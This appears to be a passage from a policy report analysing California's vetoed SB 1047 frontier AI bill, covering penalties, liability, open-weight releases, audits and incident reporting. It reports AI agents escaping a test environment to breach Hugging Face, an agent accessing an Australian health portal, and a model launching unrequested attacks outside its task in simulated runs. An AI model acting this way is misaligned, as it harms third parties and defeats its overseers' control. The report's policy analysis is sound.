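The Attorney General could have sought a civil penalty if a violation caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The penalty could have been up to 10 per cent of the model's training compute cost for a first violation and up to 30 per cent for each later one, based on market prices for cloud computing when the model was trained.

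| Training compute cost | First violation | Each later violation | Three violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $10 million | $30 million | $70 million |
| $500 million | $50 million | $150 million | $350 million |

The bill did not specify when two failures counted as one violation. It capped total penalties for related violations by auditors and cloud providers at $10 million, but set no such cap for developers. A prosecutor could have argued that a poor protocol and missing safeguards were separate violations even if both contributed to the same accident.

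SB 1047 could have penalized a developer for harm less severe than a critical harm. In the July 2026 incident, OpenAI's models broke into a database at Hugging Face. If the bill had covered those models, and a court had blamed the break-in on inadequate security at OpenAI and treated it as theft or harm to property, OpenAI could have faced a penalty even though the damage was far below $500 million.

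In *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, Weil (2024) objected to tying penalties to training costs, which may have little to do with how dangerous a model is. His criticism of the spring draft also applies to the enrolled text. The maximum penalty would have been smaller for a model that was cheap to train and enabled a disaster than for an expensive one that damaged a few computers.

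The penalties for a first violation would have been small for a company that could afford to train a model covered by the bill. If a model earned $5 billion a year, it would bring in about $96 million a week, nearly twice the maximum first penalty for a $500 million training run. Damages could have been much larger. Two of the bill's categories of critical harm started at $500 million of damage, which is 50 times the maximum first penalty for a $100 million run. The Attorney General could have sought monetary damages, legal fees and punitive damages. California's existing rules allow punitive damages only with clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. The bill did not specify how to calculate damages or whether the state had to pass them on to the victims.

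The bill would have voided any contract, including terms of service, that shifted this liability to customers or anyone else in exchange for access to the developer's products. It would also have required courts to disregard corporate structures that a company had deliberately and unreasonably set up to avoid liability. Developers could still have bought insurance.

Under the enrolled text, injunctions required neither harm nor an imminent threat. The Los Angeles Times (2024) correctly described the August version as letting the Attorney General impose penalties for harm or imminent threats, but it left out this broader power to seek injunctions. The June draft had required harm or an imminent threat for injunctions but not for penalties. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, thought the August changes loosened liability. The changes did make penalties harder to obtain, but the enrolled text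 made it easier to stop a release than the June draft had.

In its August letter, Anthropic said the power to seek injunctions before any harm occurred was substantially narrower than the pre-harm enforcement in the earlier bill, but still "a vector for overreach". Companies had reason to worry, because the California Supreme Court held in 1983 that when a public body seeks an injunction authorised by statute and shows that it will probably win, courts presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. To rebut this presumption, the defendant has to show that it would suffer serious harm. An injunction that took the company in the example offline for a week would have cost it more than its first fine.

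Still, the Attorney General would have had to persuade a judge that the company was probably breaking the law. If the model had hurt nobody, expert witnesses would have argued over test results, and the state would often have learned of the problem only after the model was in use. Injunctions would have been rare, though the fear of one could have affected many more decisions.

### Legal review and caution

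Opponents argued that vague standards cause delay even if the state never sues. They said nobody could know what a court would find unreasonable in a new kind of model, so lawyers would review every launch and usually advise caution. Choi gives this argument some support. He writes that reasonableness works poorly as a standard where experts disagree about good practice, and that long efforts to define reasonable software development have failed. He is more hopeful about AI, because there are few developers and they use similar methods. But he finds the early standards vague, including a risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that leaves the choice of measurements and thresholds to human judgement. SB 1047 required developers to consider NIST guidance, which would have given them little certainty.

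The review would not have cost much. Four lawyers working full-time for four weeks at $1,000 an hour would cost $640,000. They could do most of the work during testing, and only their final opinion would have to wait for the results. If the opinion took a week, the laboratory in the previous section's example that tests early would lose another week of internal use but still release its model in week 10.

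Delays caused by caution could have cost developers more than legal fees. A company lawyer gets the blame if a release leads to a lawsuit but seldom gets credit if it goes well, so she has reason to advise another round of tests. No one knows how often executives would have followed that advice. They already overrule lawyers when they think a competitor is about to launch.

### What negligence law already required

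Supporters replied that developers already had to take reasonable care, and legal scholars mostly agree. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) write in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that developers already had considerable exposure under tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation. In one example, researchers ask a model to write a computer worm, which escapes from the test environment and damages millions of machines. They think it plausible that the developer would be liable under existing law if it had been careless. Ramakrishnan adds that negligence law also covers a developer's internal use of a model, failure to prevent its theft, and publication of its weights. A careful lawyer would therefore already have been reviewing launches in 2024.

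The bill's largest addition was liability even when nobody had been injured. Choi compares negligence to running a red light. A driver who hurts nobody may get a ticket, but nobody can sue her for negligence. Under SB 1047, the Attorney General could have asked a judge to block a model that posed an unreasonable risk before it hurt anyone.

The other major difference concerns misuse by other people. Existing law is unsettled on whether a developer is responsible when a criminal uses its model. Courts generally excuse a defendant if the misuse was unforeseeable, and some have protected gun manufacturers even when it was foreseeable. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect that many courts would hear claims against AI developers, partly because the companies themselves have warned of misuse, but that states would differ. By banning models likely to "materially enable" a critical harm, SB 1047 would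 have largely settled this question for suits by California's Attorney General.

Noema's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives an example of how much that could matter. Suppose a criminal jailbroke an OpenAI model and used it to run a massive internet scam. If OpenAI had done all the standard tests and training before release, it would probably not be liable under current law, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold. Under SB 1047, that knowledge would have been strong evidence that the risk was unreasonable, provided the potential harm was large enough. The ban would therefore have demanded most from developers that followed standard industry practice while knowing it was inadequate.

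Negligence law also rarely compensates people for purely financial losses. Ramakrishnan describes one result as a "remedial black hole" in which a customer defrauded by a carelessly built AI sales agent currently has no negligence claim against the developer. SB 1047 treated property loss as critical harm only if a model caused it through crime-like conduct and the loss reached $500 million. It would therefore have covered fraud on a national scale but not a single customer's loss.

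The bill could have helped private plaintiffs even though only the Attorney General could sue over violations, apart from a remedy for whistleblowers. It left other laws in place, including those on negligence. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts often treat breaking a safety statute as powerful or even conclusive evidence of negligence. After a disaster, victims could have cited the bill in their own lawsuits, and the damages could easily have exceeded the state's penalty.

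Weil thought the bill too lenient and wanted strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm its model causes no matter how careful the developer was. He argued that nobody knows how to make powerful AI reliably safe, so a state would struggle to prove that a company should have used a better method when no one had invented one. That difficulty weakens the claim that the bill would have frightened developers into inaction, since the defendant would usually have known more than the prosecutor.

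Ramakrishnan warns that liability can also discourage companies from investigating their models' risks, because whatever they find can be used against them in court. The threat of damages is also a poor deterrent against a disaster so large that it would bankrupt the company anyway. He therefore concludes that frontier AI needs rules that apply before harm occurs. Five days before Newsom's veto, he had argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that detailed regulation might be premature and that tort law was the better tool, but he now writes that highly dangerous capabilities are emerging. SB 1047 would have made it harder for developers to avoid investigating risks by requiring them to test their models and keep the results, though it could not have made them test thoroughly.

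Most of a well-run laboratory's legal caution would therefore have come from ordinary negligence law. The ban would have made the laboratory more cautious mainly when a model was close to being able to help cause a catastrophe. A few weeks of hesitation in those cases would have been part of the bill's purpose.

### Open-weight models

A company that keeps a model on its own servers can monitor how people use it, block dangerous accounts, and switch it off if something goes wrong, but it loses these controls once it publishes the weights. Ramakrishnan describes open release as irreversibly giving the world everything the model can do, including anything malicious fine-tuning might bring out. Researchers have so far failed to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning.

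Meta, which published the weights of its Llama models, opposed SB 1047 partly on the ground that the original developer could be liable for what others did with a model it no longer controlled. Fei-Fei Li made a similar argument in *Fortune* in August 2024. She added that programmers would hesitate to build on a downloaded model if its developer could delete it. Context Fund objected to the duty to prevent unsafe modifications.

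The legislature dealt with the fear of deletion by limiting shutdowns to models the developer controlled. It also limited the cybersecurity duty to derivatives under the developer's control, which answers much of Context Fund's complaint. But the ban and the duty to take reasonable care over safeguards covered all derivatives, so Meta's main objection was still valid in September.

An open-weight developer would have had to assume that somebody would remove the model's safeguards, because people routinely do. If the model without them could not materially enable a critical harm, the developer could have published the weights. Otherwise, it would have had to remove the dangerous ability from the model or keep the weights private, because refusals and usage rules would have been almost no defence.

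The bill's exception for publicly available information would have helped with some models, but other covered models and their derivatives did not count as public sources. If Meta had published a covered model that could explain how to make a pathogen, xAI could not have cited it to justify publishing another like it. xAI could have cited a model trained with less than 10^26 operations, though, so the exception would have covered more information as small models improved. The exception applied only to information, so it would not have excused releasing a model that could carry out a cyberattack itself.

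Existing law gives open-weight developers a defence that the bill would have weakened. Choi notes that a developer can more easily argue that harm was unforeseeable if other people retrained the model and it then behaved very differently. SB 1047 would have required developers to test for the risks of later modifications, and a company that had done so could hardly have argued in court that the modification was unforeseeable.

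Weil conceded that the bill might substantially inhibit open-source development, but thought this was justified for models that could cause enormous damage in the wrong hands. That is hard to dispute for a model that can help build a biological weapon, but less convincing when the developer cannot tell whether its model is that dangerous. The bill gave such a developer a strong reason to wait. It might, for example, have sold access through its own servers for three months and published the weights only if it saw no alarming misuse. The delay would have mostly hurt independent researchers and small companies, since the developer could earn money from the model in the meantime.

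Enforcement would also have been weakest against open releases. A developer can publish weights in minutes, and an injunction can do little after that. The state could not have fined a reckless developer until the violation caused harm or an imminent threat, and by then the model might be on thousands of computers.

### Fine-tunes costing under $10 million

The $10 million floor that the legislature added in August gave fine-tuners very little extra protection. Reaching the compute threshold of 3 x 10^25 operations would already have cost about $42 million, at $2 an hour for an H100 chip.

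The legislature also added the floor to the definition of a covered model derivative, where it affected the original developer much more. The June draft had counted any fine-tune below 3 x 10^25 operations as a derivative, no matter how little it cost. The table shows how the enrolled text, read literally, treats a stranger's fine-tune of a published model.

| Cost of the fine-tune at $2 an hour | Status | Who has duties for it |
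|---|---|---|
| $10 million or less | Neither a covered model nor a derivative | Nobody |
| $10 million to $42 million | Derivative | The original developer |
| $42 million or more | New covered model | The fine-tuner |

Removing a model's safeguards by fine-tuning is cheap, so almost every dangerous fine-tune would be in the top row. Nobody can have intended this reading, under which Meta would have had to worry about a stranger who spent $20 million retraining Llama but not about one who spent $200.

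The definition has other odd results. It covers copies modified by means "unrelated to fine-tuning", with no minimum cost. Removing a model's refusals by editing its weights directly would therefore have created a derivative, while removing them by fine-tuning on a few thousand examples would not. A copy "combined with other software" is also a derivative, and nearly every model runs inside other software. The Attorney General could have used that clause to cover cheap fine-tunes, though a court might have held that the specific rule on fine-tuning overrides the general one.

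The state had a better argument, because the ban also applied if the *original* model would materially enable a critical harm. If a terrorist could not have built a weapon without the published weights, the original model arguably enabled the attack, however he modified it afterwards. The bill supported this reading because it required tests to consider modifications of any size and required courts to interpret it liberally. Meta's lawyers would have argued the opposite from the definition, perhaps successfully, but they would have been foolish to approve a release relying on that argument.

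### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a good test of the ban because the company released the model after rating its cybersecurity risk "Critical". On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). The company also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September, it confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra* (2026), the first time it had rated a model that high. It began releasing Astra to selected customers two days later and planned to give paying ChatGPT users access within days. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers was to get the full cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

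OpenAI has not published Astra's training compute, but a flagship model of 2026 would very likely have been covered. Its rating would also have largely settled whether the model was reasonably capable of enabling a critical harm. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, a model could reach the Critical level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. A model with that ability could plausibly do $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure.

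The case would have depended on OpenAI's safeguards, because SB 1047 did not forbid the release of dangerous models as such. Ramakrishnan cites a December 2025 report in which the UK AI Security Institute said it had found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it tested, although the best ones took longer to break. A court therefore could not reasonably have demanded perfect refusals. It would have asked how much effort it took to get past them, how quickly OpenAI noticed, and what Anthropic and Google did with models of similar ability. If the refusals held up against serious attempts to get past them, the public release would probably have been lawful.

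A model could also cause harm without anyone misusing it. The UK institute tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, as The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures do not describe the public version, which has the filters, and matter more for testers who get the model with fewer restrictions and for OpenAI's own staff. A reasonable developer would at least have limited which systems the model could reach and monitored what it did there.

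The bill could have required more of OpenAI in its internal use of Astra. The August pause implies that some work on the model had been going on under controls that OpenAI then decided were too weak. If that work was ordinary use rather than training or evaluation, the bill would have required safeguards before it began, so OpenAI would have had to pause earlier or introduce the stricter controls sooner.

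The ban would also have applied each time OpenAI relaxed the restrictions, as it plans to do under Daybreak, a programme that offers wider access and looser cyber safeguards. For each step the company would have needed evidence that the remaining risk was still reasonable. It may gather that evidence anyway, since it shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra later in September even though no law required it to. The ban would almost certainly have forbidden an open-weight release of Astra, given OpenAI's own rating of the model, because anyone could have fine-tuned away the refusals.

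## Audits, compliance statements and incident reports

SB 1047 left developers to judge their own risks, so California would have relied on an outside auditor, a senior officer, employees and cloud providers to check those judgments. These checks would have cost a large developer a few million dollars a year and were very unlikely to delay a training run or a release.

### What the auditor would have done

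The bill that the California Legislature passed would have required every developer of a covered model to hire an independent auditor each year from 1 January 2026. The auditor would have checked compliance with all of section 22603, including the ban on unreasonable risk. The requirement is most naturally read as one annual audit per developer, however many covered models it had.

The bill gave the auditor a right to see unredacted materials "as necessary" for the audit but did not mention access to the model itself. Although an auditor can tell from records whether a company ran the tests in its protocol, someone independent has to run the tests, or at least watch them, to find out whether they were any good.

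The report had to assess in detail what the developer had done to comply, list any failures the auditor found, and recommend improvements. It also had to assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge of compliance had any real power. The lead auditor had to sign the report. The developer then had to publish it and send it to the Attorney General, and could redact it only on the same grounds as its safety protocol. The Attorney General could ask for the unredacted version.

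The bill set no deadline for finishing or publishing the audit report. A developer that hired its auditor in December 2026 would arguably have complied for that year, and the public might not have seen the report until well into 2027.

### A yearly audit or a certificate before release

The June 2024 draft before the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection would have required developers, from 2028, to obtain a certificate from an accredited auditor before any use or release of a model. The enrolled text would have let a developer release a model before the audit was finished, or even after the auditor had reported many failures. The Attorney General could have used a bad report as evidence when seeking an injunction, but a judge would have had to grant it.

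The laboratory in the earlier example, which tests its models early, finishes testing two weeks after training ends and releases the model in week 10. If an auditor needs eight weeks from the end of testing to issue a certificate, the release is still on time. But employees get the model in week 10 instead of week 2, because the June draft's requirements applied to any use. At the earlier estimate of $1 million to $9.6 million for each week of lost internal use, that delay costs $8 million to $77 million for one model. If the auditor is also busy for the first six weeks, the release slips to week 16. Under the enrolled text, the laboratory loses no time in either case.

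Updates would have added to the certification burden, because the draft counted fine-tuned copies, and copies combined with other software, as derivatives. On a strict reading, a company would have needed a certificate before putting an existing model into a new app. The Frontier Model Division might have let one certificate cover many versions, but the draft did not provide for this.

An auditor might also have refused to certify a model. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with more than 45 million monthly users to have a yearly outside audit. *From regulation to reality* (van Rietschoten, van Beemdelust and Klein Tank, 2024) reports that 18 of the 19 platforms in the first round received negative opinions. In the second round, 19 of 23 services did (Gjorgjiev, de Vries and van Rietschoten, 2026). "Negative" here includes qualified opinions, which auditors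 can give to a platform that met most of its obligations. The platforms kept operating because the European audit is not a condition of doing business. If a certificate under the June draft had required a clean opinion, similar results would have kept most covered models off the market. Auditors would probably have been more lenient if a launch depended on their opinion, which would have made the certificate less meaningful.

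### Illinois

In July 2026 Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, which made Illinois the first state to require outside audits of frontier AI developers. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that he signed it despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers. The law takes effect in January 2027, and the audits start a year later. They apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model using more than 10^26 operations. Another law firm, Cooley (2026), likens the audits to those under the Digital Services Act.

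The table compares the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* with the two versions of the Californian bill.

| | June 2024 draft | Enrolled SB 1047 | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | 2028 | 2026 | 2028 |
| Subject | Covered models and derivatives, before use | The developer's compliance, yearly | The developer's compliance, yearly |
| Who may audit | Auditors accredited by a state office | Independent auditors following GovOps rules | Auditors with proven competence and no financial interest in the developer |
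| Failures listed | Not specified | Any the auditor identifies | Material ones |
| Published | Not required | Redacted report, no deadline | Summary and redacted report within 30 days |
| Needed before release | Yes | No | No |

An auditor under SB 1047 would have had to list even minor lapses, such as Anthropic's three-day delay in finishing one set of evaluations. But in Illinois, the auditor describes whether the company has "substantially complied" and can leave out trivial slips.

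Illinois also lets developers require auditors to work on the premises and forbid them to copy documents or take notes. SB 1047 gave developers no explicit right to do this, although they would surely have written similar terms into the auditor's contract. The law firm Wilson Sonsini describes the same combination of full access and protective conditions in its summary of the Illinois act as signed.

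No developer has yet gone through an Illinois audit, so the law provides no evidence of what one costs. It does show that a legislature could pass a yearly audit requirement for these companies two years after Newsom's veto. The Illinois penalties are lower than SB 1047's, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million after that, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. SB 1047's maximum penalty for harmful violations started at about $10 million for the cheapest covered model.

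### The price of an audit

Audits under the Digital Services Act are of limited use as a cost comparison because no platform is known to have published what it pays for one. The €58.2 million figure that appears in the press is the total the European Commission charged the largest platforms for supervising them (Euronews, 2025), and none of it goes to auditors.

American companies disclose their audit fees. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires listed companies to assess their controls over financial reporting, and requires the larger ones to have an outside auditor check those controls. The disclosed fee usually covers the audit of the accounts as well as the controls. The largest technology companies pay tens of millions of dollars a year for this combined work, which involves transactions and subsidiaries all over the world. An auditor under SB 1047 would have examined one safety programme,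 so the fee should have been far lower.

The best estimates of audit costs come from Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), whose *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance for audits of AI developers. At the lowest level, which they describe as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly examine particular systems. At the second, auditors see more confidential material and look at risks across the whole company. The highest two levels are not yet feasible. The paper roughly estimates that a basic audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a second-level audit about $1 million or more, and an audit at the highest level several million dollars a year.

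SB 1047 required an assessment of the whole company's compliance and internal controls, which is closest to the second level. A $1 million fee also happens to match the earlier estimate for Apollo Research's six-person team at OpenAI.

A developer would have spent at least as much on its own staff as on the auditor. The audit fee in the table is the second-level estimate, and the other figures are assumptions.

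| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor's fee | Second level of assurance | $1.00 million |
| Compliance staff | 2 people for 6 months at $500,000 a year | $0.50 million |
| Researchers answering questions | 20 people for 2 weeks at $1 million a year | $0.77 million |
| Lawyers checking redactions | 2 people for 2 weeks at $1,000 an hour | $0.16 million |
| Total | | $2.43 million |

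The total falls to $1.73 million with the cheapest basic audit and rises to $5.43 million with a $4 million audit fee. Even the highest total is about 5 per cent of the computing cost of the smallest covered model, and a company with several covered models would pay it once for all of them.

Arguments over confidentiality could add to the lawyers' time. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes negotiations in October 2026 between laboratories and outside evaluators. Two people familiar with the talks said that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought strict control over what evaluators could publish, to protect their trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said that it redacts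 only confidential information. A person with knowledge of past dealings said that the information outsiders need to judge a model's risk can overlap with what companies regard as crucial intellectual property.

SB 1047 would have settled part of this argument in advance. Developers would have made the redactions themselves, but they would have had to be able to justify them, and the Attorney General could have read the unredacted text.

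### Finding an auditor

The bill required auditors to follow "best practices for auditors", but hardly any existed for auditing AI developers. In January 2026, when the bill's first audits could have begun, Brundage and colleagues were still calling for a scheme to accredit auditors and a body to supervise them. That September, Scripps News' *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* reported that there were few industry standards for AI models or for how companies test them, and that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had been discussing a body to write some.

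Large accountancy firms could have done part of the work. They know how to check that the right person signed a document on time, and they already audit online platforms in Europe. They would have needed help to judge whether a test for biological weapons skills was sound. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors subcontract such work or form consortia.

The audits would have required few people. If five developers each needed a team the size of Apollo's, they would have needed 30 people for four months, or 10 person-years of work. But the companies could not all have shared the same few experts. One proposal in the talks that Reuters described would stop evaluators from working inside two laboratories at once, so laboratories whose audits overlapped would each need their own team. Some of the best-qualified people already work for the laboratories as paid evaluators, and it is doubtful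 whether someone who helped design a company's tests can audit them independently.

A shortage of auditors would have made audits more expensive and probably shallower. A developer that could not find an auditor would have broken the law, but that alone could not have led to a fine. If asked for an injunction, a judge would more likely have ordered the developer to keep looking than to withdraw its models.

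Under the June draft, the same shortage could have stopped releases. If the five developers each needed four certificates a year, and each certificate took half as much work as a full audit, auditors would have had to supply 20 person-years of work a year instead of 10, and do it whenever a model was ready.

The enrolled bill allowed fines of up to $10 million for related violations if auditors intentionally or recklessly broke its audit rules. This gave potential auditors, especially small non-profits, a reason to stay away. The clause was also badly drafted. It singled out auditors who violated paragraph 6 of the audit subdivision, but paragraph 6 requires developers to publish the report. The drafters presumably meant paragraph 7, which bans auditors from knowingly misrepresenting their findings.

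### Binding rules from GovOps

GovOps did not have to issue binding rules for auditors until 2027, so the first year's audits could have gone ahead without them. After that, it had to issue rules every year, consistent with federal guidance from the US AI Safety Institute and NIST.

Anthropic worried about these rules in its August letter to Newsom, noting that some of the abandoned Frontier Model Division's powers had moved to GovOps. GovOps's guidance on safety protocols was not binding, and developers could ignore an auditor's recommendations. But the audit was compulsory, and the auditor had to assess compliance with the whole section, including "reasonable care".

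Audits could have made guidance compulsory in practice. Suppose GovOps advised developers to test models for a certain skill every month, then told auditors to check whether they had. A developer could disregard the advice and test every three months, but the auditor might record a failure, which the developer would have to publish and the Attorney General could cite in court. Most companies would therefore test every month. Anthropic did not expect the rules to cause unnecessary enforcement, but it was concerned about their ambiguous wording. It also feared that badly written rules would divert audits from the safety questions that mattered.

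This was a reasonable worry about cost. The rules seem much less likely to have delayed a release, because GovOps had power over how auditors did their work but could not make developers wait for an audit before a launch. Illinois has mostly avoided the problem. Its auditors check whether the developer has written, published and followed a safety framework and met related disclosure duties, and they do not have to decide whether the company took reasonable care.

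### The officer's statement

The bill required a senior officer's statement of compliance within 30 days of a covered model's release or first use, including internal use. If employees got a covered model weeks before its announcement, as Anthropic's did with Claude Mythos Preview, the state could have received the statement before the public knew the model existed. The developer had to file again every year while the model remained in commercial or public use, so a model that never left the company needed only the initial statement.

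The officer had to cover three matters:

- the critical harms the model could reasonably cause or enable, and the outcome of the company's assessment
- the risk that the company could follow its safety protocol and still fail to prevent those harms
- how the officer checked compliance, including the documents read, the tests relied on and the contact details of any outsiders consulted

The second item is uncomfortable to put in writing. If an officer admits that the protocol might fail, the admission could be used as evidence in a future lawsuit, but an officer who claims that it can't fail would look foolish or dishonest after an accident. The bill exempted safety protocols and audit reports from disclosure under California's public records law, but not these statements. If a journalist had requested one, the Attorney General would have needed another exemption to refuse.

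The work would have been modest because the developer would already have done the assessment. Two compliance staff working for three weeks at $500,000 a year each would have cost about $58,000. A lawyer working for two weeks at $1,000 an hour would have cost $80,000, and three days of an officer's time at $5 million a year would have cost about $60,000. The total would have been roughly $200,000 for each new model, and less for a yearly renewal.

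Under the June draft, the officer would have signed the compliance statement under penalty of perjury. Even without that penalty, a sensible officer would have asked the heads of security, testing and research to confirm their parts of it in writing, as finance chiefs commonly do before they sign a company's accounts. This could easily have been the requirement's most useful effect, because those managers would have had to check whether their parts were true.

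### Employees who report problems

The Assembly privacy committee opened its June report with *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a letter in which current and former employees of frontier AI companies argued that the companies had strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight. Under the enrolled bill, developers could not stop employees from going to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, or punish them for it, if the employees had reasonable cause to believe that the company was breaking section 22603. The bill also protected reports that any AI model, covered or not, posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if nobody had broken a law. "Employee" included contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on those risks.

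Each developer would also have had to run an internal channel for anonymous complaints, update each complainant monthly, keep the records for seven years, and share complaints quarterly with the officers and directors not implicated in them. Illinois has now adopted much the same procedure, with monthly updates and quarterly summaries, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

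Updating an anonymous complainant requires a two-way anonymous mailbox, which several companies sell as a service. If a developer paid $100,000 a year for one and employed a full-time investigator for $500,000, the reporting channel would cost $600,000 a year. Listed companies such as Google and Meta already had to accept anonymous complaints about accounting, so they could have extended an existing system. Lawyers would also have had to review confidentiality agreements, a one-off job of a few weeks.

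Anthropic called the protections "overly expansive" and open to abuse. An employee who had lost an argument about a launch could have taken it to the state, and a manager might have hesitated to dismiss a poor performer who had filed a complaint. But the Attorney General would have had few other ways to learn of a dangerous model before its release, because the audit would have been annual and the officer's statement could have arrived after launch. An employee's complaint could not have stopped a release by itself, but it might have led the Attorney General to ask a court for an injunction in time.

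### Checks on cloud customers

The bill also required operators of very large computing clusters to check who was renting them. A cluster counted if it had fast internal networking and a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations a second. Reaching that capacity would take 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the peak rate used earlier, 10^15 operations a second each. The H100 runs about twice as fast with less precise numbers, and the bill did not specify a precision, so 50,000 chips might have been enough.

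The checks applied when a customer used enough computing to train a covered model. A cluster of the minimum size, running at 40 per cent of its capacity, would perform 10^26 operations in about 29 days. The operator had to record the customer's identity, business purpose, means of payment and contact details, and assess whether the customer meant to train a covered model. It also had to log the customer's IP addresses, keep records for seven years and be able to shut down the customer's models. It had to repeat the identity checks each time the customer used that much computing.

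The wording had no time limit, so it arguably covered customers who weren't training models. A company that rented 10,000 H100s to run a chatbot would use 10^26 operations in about nine and a half months. At $2 per GPU-hour, it would have paid about $139 million by then, and a cloud provider would already know the identity of a customer who pays that much. Four employees could have written the procedures in three months for about $500,000, and the later checks would have taken a few days per customer. Google and xAI would have had no customers to check when they trained models on their own machines.

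Anthropic still listed these rules among its unresolved concerns. A slow identity check might have delayed a customer's training, but large contracts of this kind take much longer to negotiate than an identity check takes.

### The 72-hour report

A developer had to report each "artificial intelligence safety incident" to the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of it, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that it had happened. The incident had to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm by one of these means:

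- a model acting on its own, other than at a user's request
- theft, escape, accidental release or malicious use of the model's weights, or unauthorised access to them
- a critical failure of technical or administrative controls
- unauthorised use of a model to cause or materially enable a critical harm

SB 1047 would have required developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt. Illinois also allows 72 hours, but most of its incident categories require death, injury or other actual harm. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Illinois shortens the deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

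SB 1047 did not prescribe what an incident report should contain, so a developer could have met the three-day deadline with a page describing what it knew so far, and written again later. Anthropic complained that the notice period was too short, and three days is too little to investigate a complicated intrusion. EU privacy law already sets a similar deadline for companies operating in Europe, which generally have 72 hours to report a breach of personal data to the regulator.

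### The breach of Hugging Face

According to OpenAI's August technical report, the attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July 2026, during a cybersecurity test of OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. If the models were covered, which is likely but unconfirmed, an incident report to California would have been due by 23 July.

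The means are easy to establish. OpenAI had asked its agents to take a test, and nobody had asked them to attack another company. The isolation meant to contain them had also failed. The exemption for reasonable evaluation covered the duties before use and the ban, but not the reporting duty, so it makes no difference that this was an evaluation.

Whether the breach demonstrably increased the risk of a *critical* harm is more debatable. OpenAI's lawyers could have argued that it only revealed an existing danger, and that a break-in at one company falls far short of mass casualties or $500 million of damage. But the risk was surely higher while the agents were loose on the internet without their safeguards than while they were contained. Many other companies also download models and software from Hugging Face, so an intruder there could harm them too. The breach probably met the definition,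 and any cautious lawyer would have advised OpenAI to report it.

### The Medicare portal

The other case concerns access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of the access in August and told the government on 10 September. Even if OpenAI learned of it on 31 August, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on 3 September, a week before the company reported it.

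This incident is less likely to have met the definition. If an agent entered the portal without a user asking it to, the means requirement is again met. But the bill defined critical infrastructure by the effect its loss would have "in the state", and losing an Australian health portal would have little effect in California. The remaining category covered models that act with little oversight in ways that would be criminal for a person. It had no geographical limit but required mass casualties or $500 million of damage, and access to a health portal could seriously harm people's privacy while falling far below that threshold. Unless the access exposed a wider failure of OpenAI's controls, the company could reasonably have decided that it did not have to report the incident to California.

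SB 1047 would also have required developers to report incidents to California's Attorney General, but not to the victim. OpenAI could have complied by reporting the access to the Attorney General on time, even if it did not tell the Australian government until September.

### The cost of reporting

A company investigates a serious incident whether or not a law requires it, so the extra cost comes from deciding what to report and writing it up. Six people working on a report for three days, at $1 million a year each, cost about $72,000, and a lawyer working 30 hours adds $30,000. At that rate, reporting both cases would have cost OpenAI about $200,000. The company would also have had to sort through minor events. If three people at $500,000 a year each spent half a day on each of 50 events a year, that would add $150,000 annually.

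Reporting an incident would not have required a developer to stop training or withdraw a model. It could have led to that indirectly, since the Attorney General might have responded by demanding the company's safety protocol and going to court soon afterwards. A developer might also have feared publicity, because the bill, unlike Illinois law, did not exempt incident reports from the public records law. Both concerns would have given developers a reason to read the definition of a safety incident narrowly, and the word "demonstrably" in that definition would have helped them do so. Failing to report could not by itself have led to a fine, so a reluctant company would have had more reason to fear that its employees would disclose the incident than that it would be penalized.

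## An estimate of the total cost to one developer

In its first year, SB 1047 would probably have cost a large developer with a mature safety framework between $4 million and $33 million, or about 1 to 7 per cent of the cost of a $500 million training run. A new entrant just over the $100 million threshold would have paid between $11 million and $42 million, a much larger share of the cost of its run. These figures are this report's own estimates, calculated below. Delaying a large training run by a week could have cost more than all the paperwork.

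### Estimates for comparable rules

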